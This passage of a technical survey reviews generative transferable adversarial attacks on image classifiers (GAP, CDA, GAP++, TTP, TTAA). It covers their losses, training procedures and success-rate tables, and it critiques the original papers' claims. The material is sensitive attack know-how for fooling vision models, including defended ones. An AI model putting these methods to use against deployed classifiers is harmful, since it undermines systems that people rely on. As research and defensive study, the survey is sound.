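In a three-class example, the surrogate's logits for a clean image are (4, 1, 0), with the true class first. The generator's perturbation changes them to (2, 3, 0), so the surrogate now predicts the second class. The softmax of (2, 3, 0) gives the true class a probability of 0.26, and ordinary cross-entropy is about 1.35. Subtracting the clean logits from the perturbed ones gives (−2, 2, 0). The softmax of this difference gives the true class only 0.016, so relativistic cross-entropy is about 4.14.

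The generator learns from the gradient of the loss, not from its value. For both losses, the magnitude of the gradient with respect to the true class's logit is 1 minus that class's softmax value.

| Logits for the altered picture | Ordinary loss | Ordinary gradient | Relativistic loss | Relativistic gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0), no change yet | 0.07 | 0.06 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| (2, 3, 0) | 1.35 | 0.74 | 4.14 | 0.98 |

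The two gradients differ most at the start. The surrogate assigns the true class a probability of 94%, so ordinary cross-entropy has almost no gradient. Subtracting the clean logits gives all three classes equal scores, which makes the gradient ten times larger. With 1,000 classes, the relativistic gradient on the true class's logit would start at 0.999. This gradient is always larger than the ordinary one if $y$ is the class that the surrogate predicts for the clean picture, because subtracting the clean logits then lowers the true class's score more than any other, and so lowers its softmax value.

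### Is the relativistic loss responsible for the gains?

Naseer and colleagues argue that larger gradients make training more efficient and the perturbations stronger. Gradient size alone probably doesn't explain these gains, because they trained the generator with Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size, so doubling every gradient would change almost nothing. But the relativistic loss also changes how much each picture contributes to the update. In a batch with one picture in each of the table's two states, the picture that already fools the surrogate has a gradient about 12 times as large as the other's under ordinary cross-entropy, but only 1.5 times as large under the relativistic loss. The generator therefore also learns from pictures that it can't yet turn into successful attacks.

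To test the loss, Naseer and colleagues trained generators on paintings with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and measured how often the generated perturbations changed other networks' predictions. Replacing ordinary cross-entropy with the relativistic version raised this fooling rate from 79.2% to 87.0% on VGG-16, from 69.3% to 77.8% on SqueezeNet and from 66.5% to 75.2% on DenseNet-121. They also split ImageNet into two sets of 500 classes and trained classifiers on each. The relativistic loss again did better when the victim was trained on classes absent from the surrogate's training data.

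These tests compared the relativistic loss with plain cross-entropy, without GAP's logarithm. In an untargeted attack, the logarithm also strengthens the weak initial signal. It would raise the gradient for the unchanged picture from 0.06 to 0.97 and reduce the gradient for the successful picture from 0.74 to 0.55. The tests therefore show that the relativistic loss is clearly better than plain cross-entropy for untargeted transfer, but not that it is better than GAP's actual loss.

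The paper's direct comparison with GAP doesn't settle this either, because the two attacks enforce ε differently and each generator attacked the same classifier used to train it. With ε at 10, CDA changed the prediction for 99.8% of images on VGG-16 and 99.1% on Inception-v3. GAP's published rates were 80.8% and 98.3%.

### Training on paintings, comics and chest X-rays

An attacker may not know what kind of images the victim model was trained on, or may not have any of them. Naseer and colleagues therefore trained generators on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics images and 10,000 chest X-rays, as well as on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. They used all the generators to alter ImageNet photographs and reported only untargeted results.

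In most of the experiments, only the training images came from another domain, and the surrogate was still an ImageNet classifier. The fooling rates below are for generators trained against Inception-v3 and tested on the 1,000 images from the 2017 contest, with ε at 16. The victims in the last two columns were adversarially trained.

| Attack | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3, adversarially trained (3-network ensemble) | Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained |
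|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM with translation-invariant smoothing | 75.2% | 59.2% | 46.9% | 37.4% |
| CDA, ImageNet | 99.1% | 98.1% | 55.4% | 36.4% |
| CDA, paintings | 99.7% | 98.9% | 69.3% | 64.8% |
| CDA, comics | 99.8% | 98.7% | 39.3% | 23.3% |
| CDA, paintings, smoothed | 98.5% | 93.6% | 85.2% | 75.9% |

Generators trained on paintings or comics did as well as those trained on ImageNet photographs against normally trained victim models, where scores were already near the maximum. In a harder test, transferring from ResNet-152 to VGG-16 with ε at 10, ImageNet training scored 95.4%, compared with 87.0% for paintings and 88.9% for comics.

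The paper reports average gains of 46.6% and 86.5% over the smoothed version of DIM on normal and adversarially trained victims. It calls these gains "absolute", but they are relative. In percentage points the gains are 31.6 and 37.9, which is still a very large lead for an attack that makes one forward pass per picture. CDA didn't beat every older method. When transferring from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 with ε at 10, an older attack that adds one fixed pattern to every picture reached 63.4%, while CDA's three generators reached 48% to 58%.

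The smoothed version blurs the generator's raw output with a 3 by 3 Gaussian kernel before clipping. Like translation-invariant smoothing, this raises success against adversarially trained networks and slightly lowers it against normal ones. Over ten training passes through the paintings, success kept rising against a normal Inception-ResNet-v2 but fell against its adversarially trained counterpart, so Naseer and colleagues stopped training early when they attacked adversarially trained networks.

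A stricter experiment took the surrogate from another domain as well. CheXNet is a DenseNet-121 that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, so neither its training pictures nor its labels have anything to do with ImageNet's classes. Naseer and colleagues trained generators on CheXNet and tested them on three ImageNet classifiers with all 50,000 validation images. At ε = 16 the fooling rates were:

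| Perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.8% | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| CDA, chest X-rays | 62.1% | 34.5% | 31.8% |
| CDA, paintings | 66.5% | 47.5% | 44.5% |
| CDA, comics | 67.8% | 51.8% | 50.4% |

Random noise alone changes a quarter to a third of the labels, so the gain over noise matters more than the success rate itself. The gain was 26 to 34 points with comics. With X-rays, it was 28 points on VGG-19 but less than 9 on the other two victims. DenseNet-121, the victim with the same architecture as CheXNet, was the hardest to fool. The success rates of about 88% and 72% given for this experiment in the paper's conclusion are for ε = 32, where noise alone reaches 40% to 61%.

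These rates are far below the 99% in the paper's abstract, which comes from generators trained against an ImageNet classifier. Such a classifier carries a lot of information about ImageNet, even if the generator is trained on other pictures. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) objects that earlier targeted attacks claimed to be cross-domain but used the victim's data both to train the surrogate and to compute the loss. A targeted attacker can't easily avoid this, because a surrogate that has never learned the class "fire engine" has no output for that class to train the generator with.

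The choice of training images also affects targeted attacks. Yang and colleagues trained their own generator on three image sets, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The targeted success rate on DenseNet-201 was 79.9% with ImageNet (1.2 million images), 70.3% with MS-COCO (82,000 everyday photographs) and 60.4% with comics (50,000 images). The decline may be partly due to the smaller size of the last two sets.

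### Which loss does CDA use as a targeted attack?

The 2019 paper gives a formula for targeted attacks, though it reports no targeted results. The generator minimizes

$$J(x',t) + J(x,y),$$

where $x'$ is the altered picture. The second term is the surrogate's loss on the clean picture. Since the surrogate is frozen and the clean picture doesn't depend on the generator, this term is a constant and has no effect on training. The formula therefore reduces to plain cross-entropy, which is GAP's loss without the logarithm, and contains nothing relativistic. (The paper's summary of the training algorithm assigns this formula to untargeted attacks and the relativistic one to targeted attacks, presumably by mistake.)

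In the best-known targeted comparison, the 2021 TTP paper, however, CDA's loss was apparently relativistic. Naseer and colleagues, who include four of CDA's five inventors, describe their baselines there as GAP with cross-entropy and CDA with relativistic cross-entropy, and they say the same in the notes to the TTP code. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) also describes CDA by its relativistic objective. But the TTP paper doesn't give the targeted formula, and Yang and colleagues don't state which loss they used for CDA. The code published with *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* doesn't settle the matter, since its example training command specifies a surrogate, a set of images and ε, but no target class.

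The obvious targeted version of the relativistic loss would subtract the clean logits as before and minimize the cross-entropy of the difference with the target class, but this would undo the loss's advantage in untargeted attacks. If the clean logits are again (4, 1, 0), the target is the second class, and the perturbation has changed the logits to (3, 2, 0), the surrogate still predicts the true class and gives the target a probability of 0.26. Ordinary cross-entropy has a gradient of 0.74 on the target's logit. The difference is (−1, 1, 0), and its softmax already gives the target 0.67, so the relativistic gradient is only 0.33. The relativistic loss measures how far the target's logit has risen from its low clean value, but the attack succeeds only if that logit becomes the largest.

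The argument from larger gradients therefore doesn't explain CDA's targeted results. In the 2021 comparison, CDA's scores ranged from 0.2 points below GAP's to 11 points above, and the different ways of enforcing ε could account for some of the difference.

### How far success falls when there is a target

Yang and colleagues trained CDA for eight target classes and tested each generator on the same 1,000 contest images that the 2019 paper had used. They also used the same surrogate (Inception-v3), ε (16) and training set (ImageNet), so their targeted rates can be compared with the original untargeted ones.

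| Victim | Untargeted, 2019 | Targeted, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 99.1% | 57.6% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 97.5% | 60.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 98.1% | 37.1% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained (3-network ensemble) | 55.4% | 1.5% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained (4-network ensemble) | 60.5% | 2.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 36.4% | 1.2% |

A generator that almost always fools a normally trained victim thus makes it predict a chosen class on only 37% to 60% of images, and hardly ever does so with adversarially trained victims. Part of the drop on adversarially trained victims may come from training time, since training of the untargeted generators for those victims had stopped early.

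Smoothing also harms targeted attacks more than untargeted ones. For the generator trained on ImageNet, it lowered untargeted success on Inception-v4 by less than 4 points but targeted success from 57.6% to 31.3%. On the surrogate, targeted success fell from 94.2% to 69.7%. The perturbation apparently needs fine detail to produce a particular class. CDA adds the blur only after training, so the generator never learns to compensate for it. Yang and colleagues trained their own generator with the blur included and reached 32% to 40% on the three adversarially trained victims, compared with about 5% for smoothed CDA.

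### Why each target needs its own generator

Yang and colleagues had to train eight CDA generators, one for each of their target classes. An iterative attack can switch targets by changing $t$ in its loss, because it computes that loss anew for every picture. A basic generator uses the loss only during training, which sets its weights to add the features of a single class. Its only input is the picture, so the attacker cannot choose another class after training. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would therefore take 1,000 generators.

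Mao and colleagues demonstrated this with GAP on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained five generators, each to target a different digit. Each generator hit its own target on 11.5% to 12.5% of images and each of the other four targets on at most 2.3%.

Their solution, GAP++, makes the target label a second input. The generator first shrinks the picture and passes it through the residual blocks as usual. Before the layers that enlarge the result, GAP++ attaches the label to the features as extra channels, so that the remaining layers can produce a different perturbation for each label. It then scales the output as GAP does. During training it pairs the pictures with different targets and minimizes

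$$\sum_{x}\sum_{t \neq c(x)} J\big(x+\delta(x,t),\, t\big),$$

where $c(x)$ is the surrogate's label for the clean picture and $\delta(x,t)$ is the scaled perturbation for target $t$. The same generator also makes untargeted attacks. For these the label input is all zeros, and the loss aims at the class that the surrogate finds least likely.

Mao and colleagues tested GAP++ only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, and only on the classifiers it was trained against. They acknowledge that it transfers poorly. On MNIST, with ε at 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, one GAP++ generator hit the five targets 11.6% to 13.3% of the time, slightly more often than five separate GAP generators. These rates are very low for an attack on the classifier used in training. GAP++ made the classifier mislabel about half the images, but usually as a class other than the target.

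The MNIST figures are also inconsistent. FGSM's listed target rates are about 11%, but the classifier still labelled 93.4% of FGSM's images correctly, which leaves only 6.6% wrong. Counting images that already belonged to the target class would explain FGSM's rates, but it wouldn't fit the very low rates that the GAP generators had on each other's targets. GAP++ shows that one generator can take a target label as input, but it gives little evidence of how well such a generator works.

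### Conditional generators on ImageNet

The idea of a shared generator is slightly older than GAP++. *Once a MAN* (2019) noted that existing generators could attack only one class each, and it trained a single generator for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. According to Yang and colleagues, the paper found that having so many classes made transfer difficult.

Yang and colleagues found the same limit. Their generator uses a small extra network to turn the label into a vector, then copies that vector to every position of the feature map and joins it to the picture's features. With eight targets and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the single generator averaged 51.1% success on six normally trained victims, against 45.1% for the eight CDA generators. It also used the smooth limit on the perturbation in place of CDA's clipping, so the lead isn't due to conditioning alone. Success declined when they gave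 one generator many more targets.

Yang and colleagues therefore trained 20 generators with 50 targets each to cover all 1,000 classes, and average success on the six victims was 29.1%. Generators given similar classes trained less well and transferred less than those given dissimilar ones, so they used a sampling method that spreads similar classes across different generators.

A label identifies the target class without describing its appearance, so the generator has to learn what the class looks like entirely from the surrogate. *CLIP-Guided Networks for Transferable Targeted Attacks* attributes the modest transfer of earlier conditional generators to this limitation. It adds guidance from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with written descriptions, as a second source of information about the target class.

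## TTP: training a generator to match the target class's distribution

GAP and CDA train a generator with a loss that depends on the surrogate's score for the target label. Transferable Targeted Perturbations (TTP), which Naseer and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead uses about 1,300 photographs of the target class. The generator learns to alter pictures so that the surrogate responds to them as it does to those photographs. FDA also learns from pictures of the target class, but unlike TTP, it needs extra classifiers and a search for the best layer.

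Naseer and colleagues argue that class boundaries differ between networks, so a perturbation designed to cross one network's boundary transfers badly. They expect better transfer from a perturbation that imitates the target class as a whole.

### One training step

Like GAP and CDA, TTP needs one generator per target class. The source pictures are 50,000 random ImageNet training images. Training repeats these steps:

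1. Draw a batch of source pictures and, independently, a batch of target-class photographs.
2. Make an augmented copy of each source picture with a random change, such as rotating, cropping, flipping, shifting the colours or turning it grey.
3. Pass the source pictures and their copies through the generator, which outputs a whole image for each.
4. Blur each output with a 3 by 3 Gaussian kernel and clip it to within ε of the picture it came from.
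5. Pass the altered pictures, the altered copies and the target photographs through the frozen surrogate, compute the loss from its outputs, and update the generator's weights.

If $G(x)$ is the generator's output and $W$ the blurring kernel, the fourth step is

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\big(\min(x+\epsilon,\; \max(W * G(x),\; x-\epsilon))\big),$$

where the outer clip keeps pixel values valid. The blur comes before the limit on ε, so it can't push any value past that limit. Unlike CDA's generator, TTP's trains with the blur in place.

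DIM transforms the image after perturbing it, whereas TTP transforms the clean image and its generator then adds a new perturbation. Naseer and colleagues say that training on augmented copies favours target features that survive the different transformations other networks apply. But TTP never rotates or crops the perturbation itself, so a simpler explanation is that augmentation helps by giving the generator more varied training images.

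### Matching the surrogate's outputs

For each altered picture the surrogate outputs probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and for the target photograph paired with it $q_1, \dots, q_n$. TTP compares the two lists by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j},$$

which is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the surrogate knows only "cat" and "fire truck". It gives an altered cat the probabilities (0.7, 0.3) and a photograph of a fire truck (0.2, 0.8). Then

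$$D(p\,\|\,q) = 0.7\log\tfrac{0.7}{0.2} + 0.3\log\tfrac{0.3}{0.8} \approx 0.877 - 0.294 = 0.583,$$

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = 0.2\log\tfrac{0.2}{0.7} + 0.8\log\tfrac{0.8}{0.3} \approx -0.251 + 0.785 = 0.534.$$

The result depends on the order, so TTP computes it in both orders and adds the results, which gives about 1.12 here. The first loss term, $L$, is this sum averaged over the batch. The second, $L^{aug}$, is the same average for the altered copies.

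$D(q\,\|\,p)$ equals the cross-entropy between $q$ and $p$ minus a quantity that doesn't depend on the generator. If the surrogate gave every fire-truck photograph a probability of exactly 1 for "fire truck", minimizing $D(q\,\|\,p)$ would be the same as minimizing ordinary cross-entropy with the label "fire truck".

The two losses differ on real outputs, which are less tidy. For example, two altered cat images might both get 0.7 for "fire truck", with the remaining 0.3 going to "cat" for one and "garbage truck" for the other. Cross-entropy with the label is 0.36 for both. TTP's loss is lower for the second if the surrogate tends to confuse real fire trucks with garbage trucks more than with cats. So TTP's loss also pushes the generator to remove traces of the original class.

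These terms do somewhat less than the name "distribution matching" suggests. Each comparison pairs one altered picture with one photograph drawn at random, and the generator receives only the source picture, so it can't tailor its result to that photograph. The best output for every altered picture is therefore a compromise between the outputs for the photographs. If half the photographs produce (0.9, 0.1) and half (0.5, 0.5), with the target class first, $D(q\,\|\,p)$ is lowest on average when $p$ gives the target 0.70, and $D(p\,\|\,q)$ when $p$ gives it 0.75. The generator learns to reproduce the surrogate's typical response to the class, but these two terms don't reward it for reproducing the variety in those responses.

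### Matching similarities within a batch

The third term looks at how the pictures in a batch relate to each other. Let $z(\cdot)$ be the surrogate's raw output, $x'_i$ an altered picture, $\tilde{x}'_j$ an altered copy and $u_i$ a target photograph. TTP computes two tables of cosine similarities,

$$S^s_{ij} = \cos\big(z(x'_i),\, z(\tilde{x}'_j)\big), \qquad S^t_{ij} = \cos\big(z(u_i),\, z(u_j)\big).$$

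It applies a softmax to each row, which gives $\bar{S}^s$ and $\bar{S}^t$, and adds up the KL divergences in both directions:

$$L^{sim} = \sum_{i,j} \bar{S}^t_{ij} \log\frac{\bar{S}^t_{ij}}{\bar{S}^s_{ij}} + \sum_{i,j} \bar{S}^s_{ij} \log\frac{\bar{S}^s_{ij}}{\bar{S}^t_{ij}}.$$

The photographs all show the same class, so the surrogate's outputs for them should be fairly similar. The source pictures come from many classes. In a batch of three, a row for the photographs might be (1, 0.8, 0.6) and a row for the altered pictures (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), meaning that an altered picture resembles its own copy but not the others. The softmax turns these rows into about (0.40, 0.33, 0.27) and (0.51, 0.26, 0.23), which add about 0.05 to the loss. To reduce this, the generator has to make the surrogate's outputs for altered pictures of different objects more similar. Cosines can't exceed 1, so the rows stay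 rather flat after the softmax and each adds little to the loss.

The full loss is the plain sum $L + L^{aug} + L^{sim}$. The target label appears nowhere in it.

### What each part contributes

Naseer and colleagues ran an ablation in which they added TTP's components one at a time. They used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate and chose a difficult victim, a VGG-16 trained on stylized ImageNet. In this version of ImageNet, each photograph is repainted in the style of an artwork, so a network has to rely more on shapes than on textures. The budget ε was 16, and each success rate is an average over ten target classes.

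With only the first loss term, TTP succeeded more than twice as often as GAP or CDA. Blurring raised its success rate slightly, augmented copies raised it a lot, and the similarity term raised it further. TTP's generator did better after one epoch (one pass through the source pictures) than GAP's and CDA's did after 20. TTP therefore needed far less training, even accounting for the augmented copies, which double the number of altered pictures per epoch.

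However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. TTP's generator learns from 1,300 photographs of the target class, which GAP and CDA don't use, and Naseer and colleagues didn't test cross-entropy with that information provided in another form. The doubling also depends on the victim network. With the same surrogate, TTP's rates against normally trained networks are well under twice CDA's.

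The paper's appendix lists augmentation results for each of the ten classes. The rows below are a selection, all with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Target class | VGG-16, no augmentation | VGG-16, augmentation | Stylized VGG-16, no augmentation | Stylized VGG-16, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippopotamus | 43.9% | 94.9% | 40.9% | 68.7% |
| Snowmobile | 41.3% | 70.4% | 6.2% | 35.4% |
| French bulldog | 49.0% | 63.7% | 0.5% | 11.6% |
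| Parachute | 89.4% | 89.8% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Great grey owl | 56.5% | 56.7% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Average of all ten | 63.5% | 78.8% | 17.8% | 30.3% |

The similarity term needs the augmented copies, so removing them presumably removed that term too, and the gains may come from both. The gains also vary widely by target: hippopotamus alone accounts for a third of the average gain on the ordinary VGG-16, while owl hardly benefits. On the stylized network, augmentation slightly lowered the rates for parachute and owl, although according to the appendix, augmentation and training on several surrogates help for every target.

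Training against four ResNets of different depths raised the averages to 89.1% and 53.6%. To explain why using several networks of one family helps, Naseer and colleagues looked at the generator's output before clipping, with "snowmobile" as the target. The generator trained against DenseNet-121 produced mostly the vehicle's blades, while the one trained against DenseNet-169 produced mostly the pine trees that tend to stand behind snowmobiles. Because the two networks are so similar, this difference suggests that what TTP learns about a class depends on the surrogate.

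### Does TTP do without class boundaries?

In the notes to their code, Naseer and colleagues write that TTP relies on neither labels nor classification boundaries. Gu and colleagues, citing them, describe generators in general as less reliant on the surrogate's class boundaries. This departs from the original argument, in which Naseer and colleagues criticize two generative attacks, GAP and CDA, for relying on those boundaries.

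The claim is hard to accept for most of TTP's experiments. The paper describes matching pictures in the surrogate's "latent space", but with an ordinary ImageNet classifier the outputs it matches are the 1,000 class logits, which define the class boundaries. If an altered picture's logits match those of a fire-truck photograph, the surrogate classifies it as a fire truck, and TTP's generator for ResNet-50 did make ResNet-50 output the target class for 97% of images. The surrogate also needed labels for all 1.2 million of its training images to learn those logits.

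Naseer and colleagues tested the claim in one experiment by replacing the classifier with MoCo, a network trained without labels to recognize different views of the same photograph. MoCo outputs a list of features, none of which stands for a class. TTP still applies the softmax to them, which yields positive numbers that add up to 1 but aren't the probability of anything, and the rest of the loss works as before. With ten target classes and ε at 16, the generator trained this way transferred better than those of GAP and CDA, which were trained using classifiers that had learned from labels.

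That is strong evidence that a generator can learn to target a class without using a decision boundary for it. The attack still needs some labelling, because somebody had to pick out 1,300 pictures of fire trucks, even though the loss doesn't use their labels. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) accordingly defines TTP's target samples as images whose true label is the target class. But 1,300 sorted photographs are much easier to obtain than a labelled collection of 1.2 million.

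Later work on untargeted attacks also found that attacks trained on features learned without labels transfer well. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained generators to push a picture's features away from their original values, with ε at 10. A generator trained through MAE, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, fooled ResNet-50 on 78.1% of images and DenseNet-121 on 86.4%. CDA, trained through a transformer of the same design that had learned from labels, reached 74.3% and 90.1%, so the label-free network was about as good a surrogate. Adding DINO, another label-free transformer, raised the rates to 81.7% and 94.8%.

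TTP's target photographs also come from the victim's training set, which *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) calls data leakage. Training on paintings doesn't remove the leakage, because the paintings replace only the source pictures.

Their alternative gives the generator a picture of the target as a second input and trains it to match that picture's features at a middle layer of the surrogate. They trained it only on ImageNet and then attacked classifiers for 200 bird species, hitting the chosen species 5.9% to 12.8% of the time, where chance is 0.5%. A CLIP-guided generator stayed at chance level. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* likewise reports targeted transfer between networks that have no labels in common. So the surrogate's labels need not include the target class, although the success rates on birds are far below TTP's on ImageNet.

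### Adding a discriminator for internal features

Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023), object that the surrogate's final output describes the target class too thinly. Their generator, called TTAA, keeps TTP's symmetric KL divergence on the outputs and adds a second network, a small classifier with four convolutional layers. It receives feature maps from a layer inside the surrogate and learns to tell those of real target photographs from those of altered pictures. If $d(r)$ is the probability it assigns to a feature map $r$ being real, the generator minimizes

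$$L_{KL} - \sum_i \log d(r_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the feature map of the $i$-th altered picture.

*Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) describes TTAA as a combination of TTP and FDA. Unlike FDA, TTAA trains its feature classifier alongside the generator during the attack, as in a GAN. Once the generator produces a pattern that the classifier mistakes for the target class, the classifier can learn to reject it.

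TTAA also erases random squares of the perturbation during training, so that the generator can't concentrate the perturbation in one part of the picture. TTAA has no counterpart to TTP's augmented copies or similarity term. In the ablation, the KL term alone transferred worst, adding the feature classifier improved transfer considerably, and erasing squares improved it further.

The tests used three target classes (great grey owl, goose and French bulldog), 10,000 pictures and ε = 16. The last two columns show results when the generator was both trained and tested on paintings instead of ImageNet photographs.

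| Surrogate → victim | TTP | TTAA | TTP, paintings | TTAA, paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 → DenseNet-121 | 41.2% | 95.1% | 42.5% | 39.1% |
| VGG-19 → ResNet-50 | 28.8% | 79.2% | 28.0% | 32.6% |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 78.6% | 90.5% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| ResNet-50 → ResNet-152 | 78.4% | 80.5% | 53.9% | 73.4% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 62.8% | 81.7% | 51.7% | 65.2% |

With photographs, TTAA's gain over TTP was largest when the surrogate was VGG-19, from which FDA and TTP both transfer poorly. With paintings, nearly all of that gain disappeared, and TTAA did slightly worse than TTP against DenseNet-121. TTAA kept a lead of 7 to 20 points from the other two surrogates in these pairs. Three target classes are also few for such a comparison, because rates vary widely between classes. In TTP's appendix, the rates for these three on VGG-16 range from 57% to 84%.

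## All the baselines on one ImageNet test, 2021

The papers that introduced MIM, DIM, FDA, GAP and CDA used different images, victim models and ways of choosing targets, so their published success rates can't be used to rank the methods. When Naseer and colleagues introduced TTP in 2021, they ran it and the older attacks on the same test. They used the ten target classes that Inkawhich and colleagues had drawn at random for FDA: great grey owl, goose, French bulldog, hippopotamus, cannon, fire engine, Model T, parachute, snowmobile and street sign.

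Each score is an average over the ten targets, with 49,950 validation images per target (499,500 altered images in total) and ε set to 16. Naseer and colleagues ran the baselines with the default settings or code that each attack's inventors had published.

The test covers three surrogates, each with four victims, and the table gives five of these twelve pairs. WideResNet is a ResNet-50 with wider layers. Po-TRIP is the attack from *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*. It replaces cross-entropy with a different loss and also pushes the picture away from its original class.

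| Attack | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | VGG-19 → ResNet-50 | VGG-19 → WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.38% | 0.92% | 1.78% | 0.30% | 0.25% |
| MIM | 3.37% | 1.58% | 2.71% | 0.68% | 0.47% |
| DIM | 15.47% | 9.14% | 9.06% | 2.08% | 1.29% |
| DIM-TI | 2.12% | 0.79% | 1.18% | 0.66% | 0.45% |
| Po-TRIP | 19.43% | 12.01% | 11.21% | 3.21% | 2.01% |
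| GAP | 71.72% | 58.47% | 47.85% | 15.83% | 7.78% |
| CDA | 73.57% | 64.58% | 54.28% | 16.22% | 8.35% |
| TTP | 81.64% | 78.15% | 68.72% | 45.87% | 32.63% |

### Generators against iterative attacks

In all twelve pairs, GAP, the oldest of the generators, hit the target three to five times as often as Po-TRIP, the best iterative attack in the table. The iterative attacks were slightly ahead on the surrogates themselves, where MIM, DIM and Po-TRIP hit the target on 98.8% to 99.9% of images and the three generators on 96.3% to 98.5%.

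MIM's rates were also low in earlier tests. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* and the follow-up by Inkawhich and colleagues both reported about 3% for it from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

Translation-invariant smoothing made DIM much worse. DIM-TI scored below DIM in all twelve pairs, below MIM in ten and below plain PGD in seven. The smoothing also lowered success on the surrogates from about 99% to 89%. If Naseer and colleagues kept the default 15 by 15 kernel, that may be the reason, because it works better against defended models than against the undefended ones tested here. DIM without smoothing is the fairer baseline for this test.

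GAP and CDA have similar scores. Averaged over the four victims, CDA leads by 5.2 points from ResNet-50, 6.6 from DenseNet-121 and only 0.2 from VGG-19. The tables give no spread between repeated training runs, so it's hard to know how much of these gaps is due to chance.

TTP's lead over CDA depends heavily on the surrogate. It averages 10 points with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 14 with DenseNet-121 and 26 with VGG-19. The paper's abstract cites the transfer from VGG-19 to WideResNet, where TTP succeeded four times as often as the best earlier generator and 16 times as often as the best iterative attack. For the transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the same ratios are 1.1 and 4.2.

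TTP also worked without photographs as source pictures. When Naseer and colleagues trained its generators to alter paintings instead, still using target photographs, the success rate changed by between −5.1 and +3.1 points across the twelve pairs. It rose to 84.76% for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

### From ten targets to a hundred

Each figure is based on half a million images, so the choice of images adds little error. But there are only ten target classes, and TTP's success varies widely between them. If those ten are treated as a random sample of ImageNet's thousand classes, TTP's average success from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 has a standard error of about 4 points. Differences between attacks should depend less on the choice of classes, since every attack used the same ten.

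Naseer and colleagues therefore repeated part of the test with 100 targets, one from each of 100 groups of ten classes. They tested only the three generative attacks, with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. Even this required 100 generators per attack. The ten-target rates are in brackets. The stylized victim is a ResNet-50 trained only on stylized ImageNet.

| Victim | GAP | CDA | TTP |
|---|---|---|---|
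| VGG-19 | 47.9% (58.5%) | 53.4% (64.6%) | 69.6% (78.2%) |
| DenseNet-121 | 58.1% (71.7%) | 60.3% (73.6%) | 77.5% (81.6%) |
| ResNet-152 | 54.7% (64.9%) | 57.7% (70.3%) | 75.7% (80.6%) |
| WideResNet | 49.7% (61.8%) | 51.2% (69.3%) | 74.6% (78.3%) |
| Stylized ResNet-50 | 7.1% (13.0%) | 7.6% (9.2%) | 31.0% (30.2%) |

The original ten target classes are easier than average, especially for the older generators. With a hundred classes instead of ten, GAP and CDA lost 10 to 18 points on the four ordinary victim models, and TTP lost 4 to 9. The hundred classes include the original ten, so the drop on the other ninety is slightly larger. Against DenseNet-121, CDA's average over those ninety works out to 58.9% and TTP's to 77.0%.

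The ten-class test understates TTP's advantage. With ResNet-50 as the source model, TTP leads CDA by 8 to 14 points in that test and by 16 to 23 points with more classes. GAP and CDA remain close, with CDA ahead by 1.6 to 5.5 points on the ordinary victims. Success still varies a lot between classes. Against DenseNet-121, TTP reached 95.2% for "lipstick" and 49.6% for "rapeseed".

### AA and FDA on fewer images

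AA and FDA appear in a separate table, which uses a smaller set of source images, following FDA's own test. For each target, the source images are the 450 validation images of the other nine target classes, so each attack produces 4,500 altered images across the ten targets instead of 499,500. The rates below have as many decimals as Naseer and colleagues printed.

| Attack | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 → VGG-19 | VGG-19 → ResNet-50 |
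|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| FDA, one layer | 21.0% | 16.0% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 2.1% |
| FDA(N) | 48.3% | 32.1% | 48.3% | 42.0% | 5.4% |
| CDA | 75.68% | 68.55% | 53.73% | 44.84% | 17.09% |
| TTP | 84.42% | 79.04% | 69.60% | 61.75% | 47.07% |

The smaller set seems to be a good substitute for the full one, because the rates for CDA and TTP are all within 4 points of their full-test values.

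Naseer and colleagues conclude that generators are far better than single-image attacks, whether those attacks use the output or internal features. The table supports this when the source model is ResNet-50 or VGG-19. When the source is DenseNet-121, however, FDA(N) is within 6 points of CDA on ResNet-50 and within 3 on VGG-19, and only TTP is far ahead.

### Were the FDA figures rerun or copied?

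Naseer and colleagues don't state which of these figures come from their own runs, and the evidence is mixed. The one-layer FDA rates look copied from FDA's paper. The two values of 34.0% from DenseNet-121 match the average published there, and the averages from ResNet-50 (18.5%) and VGG-19 (2.6%) are close to the published ones.

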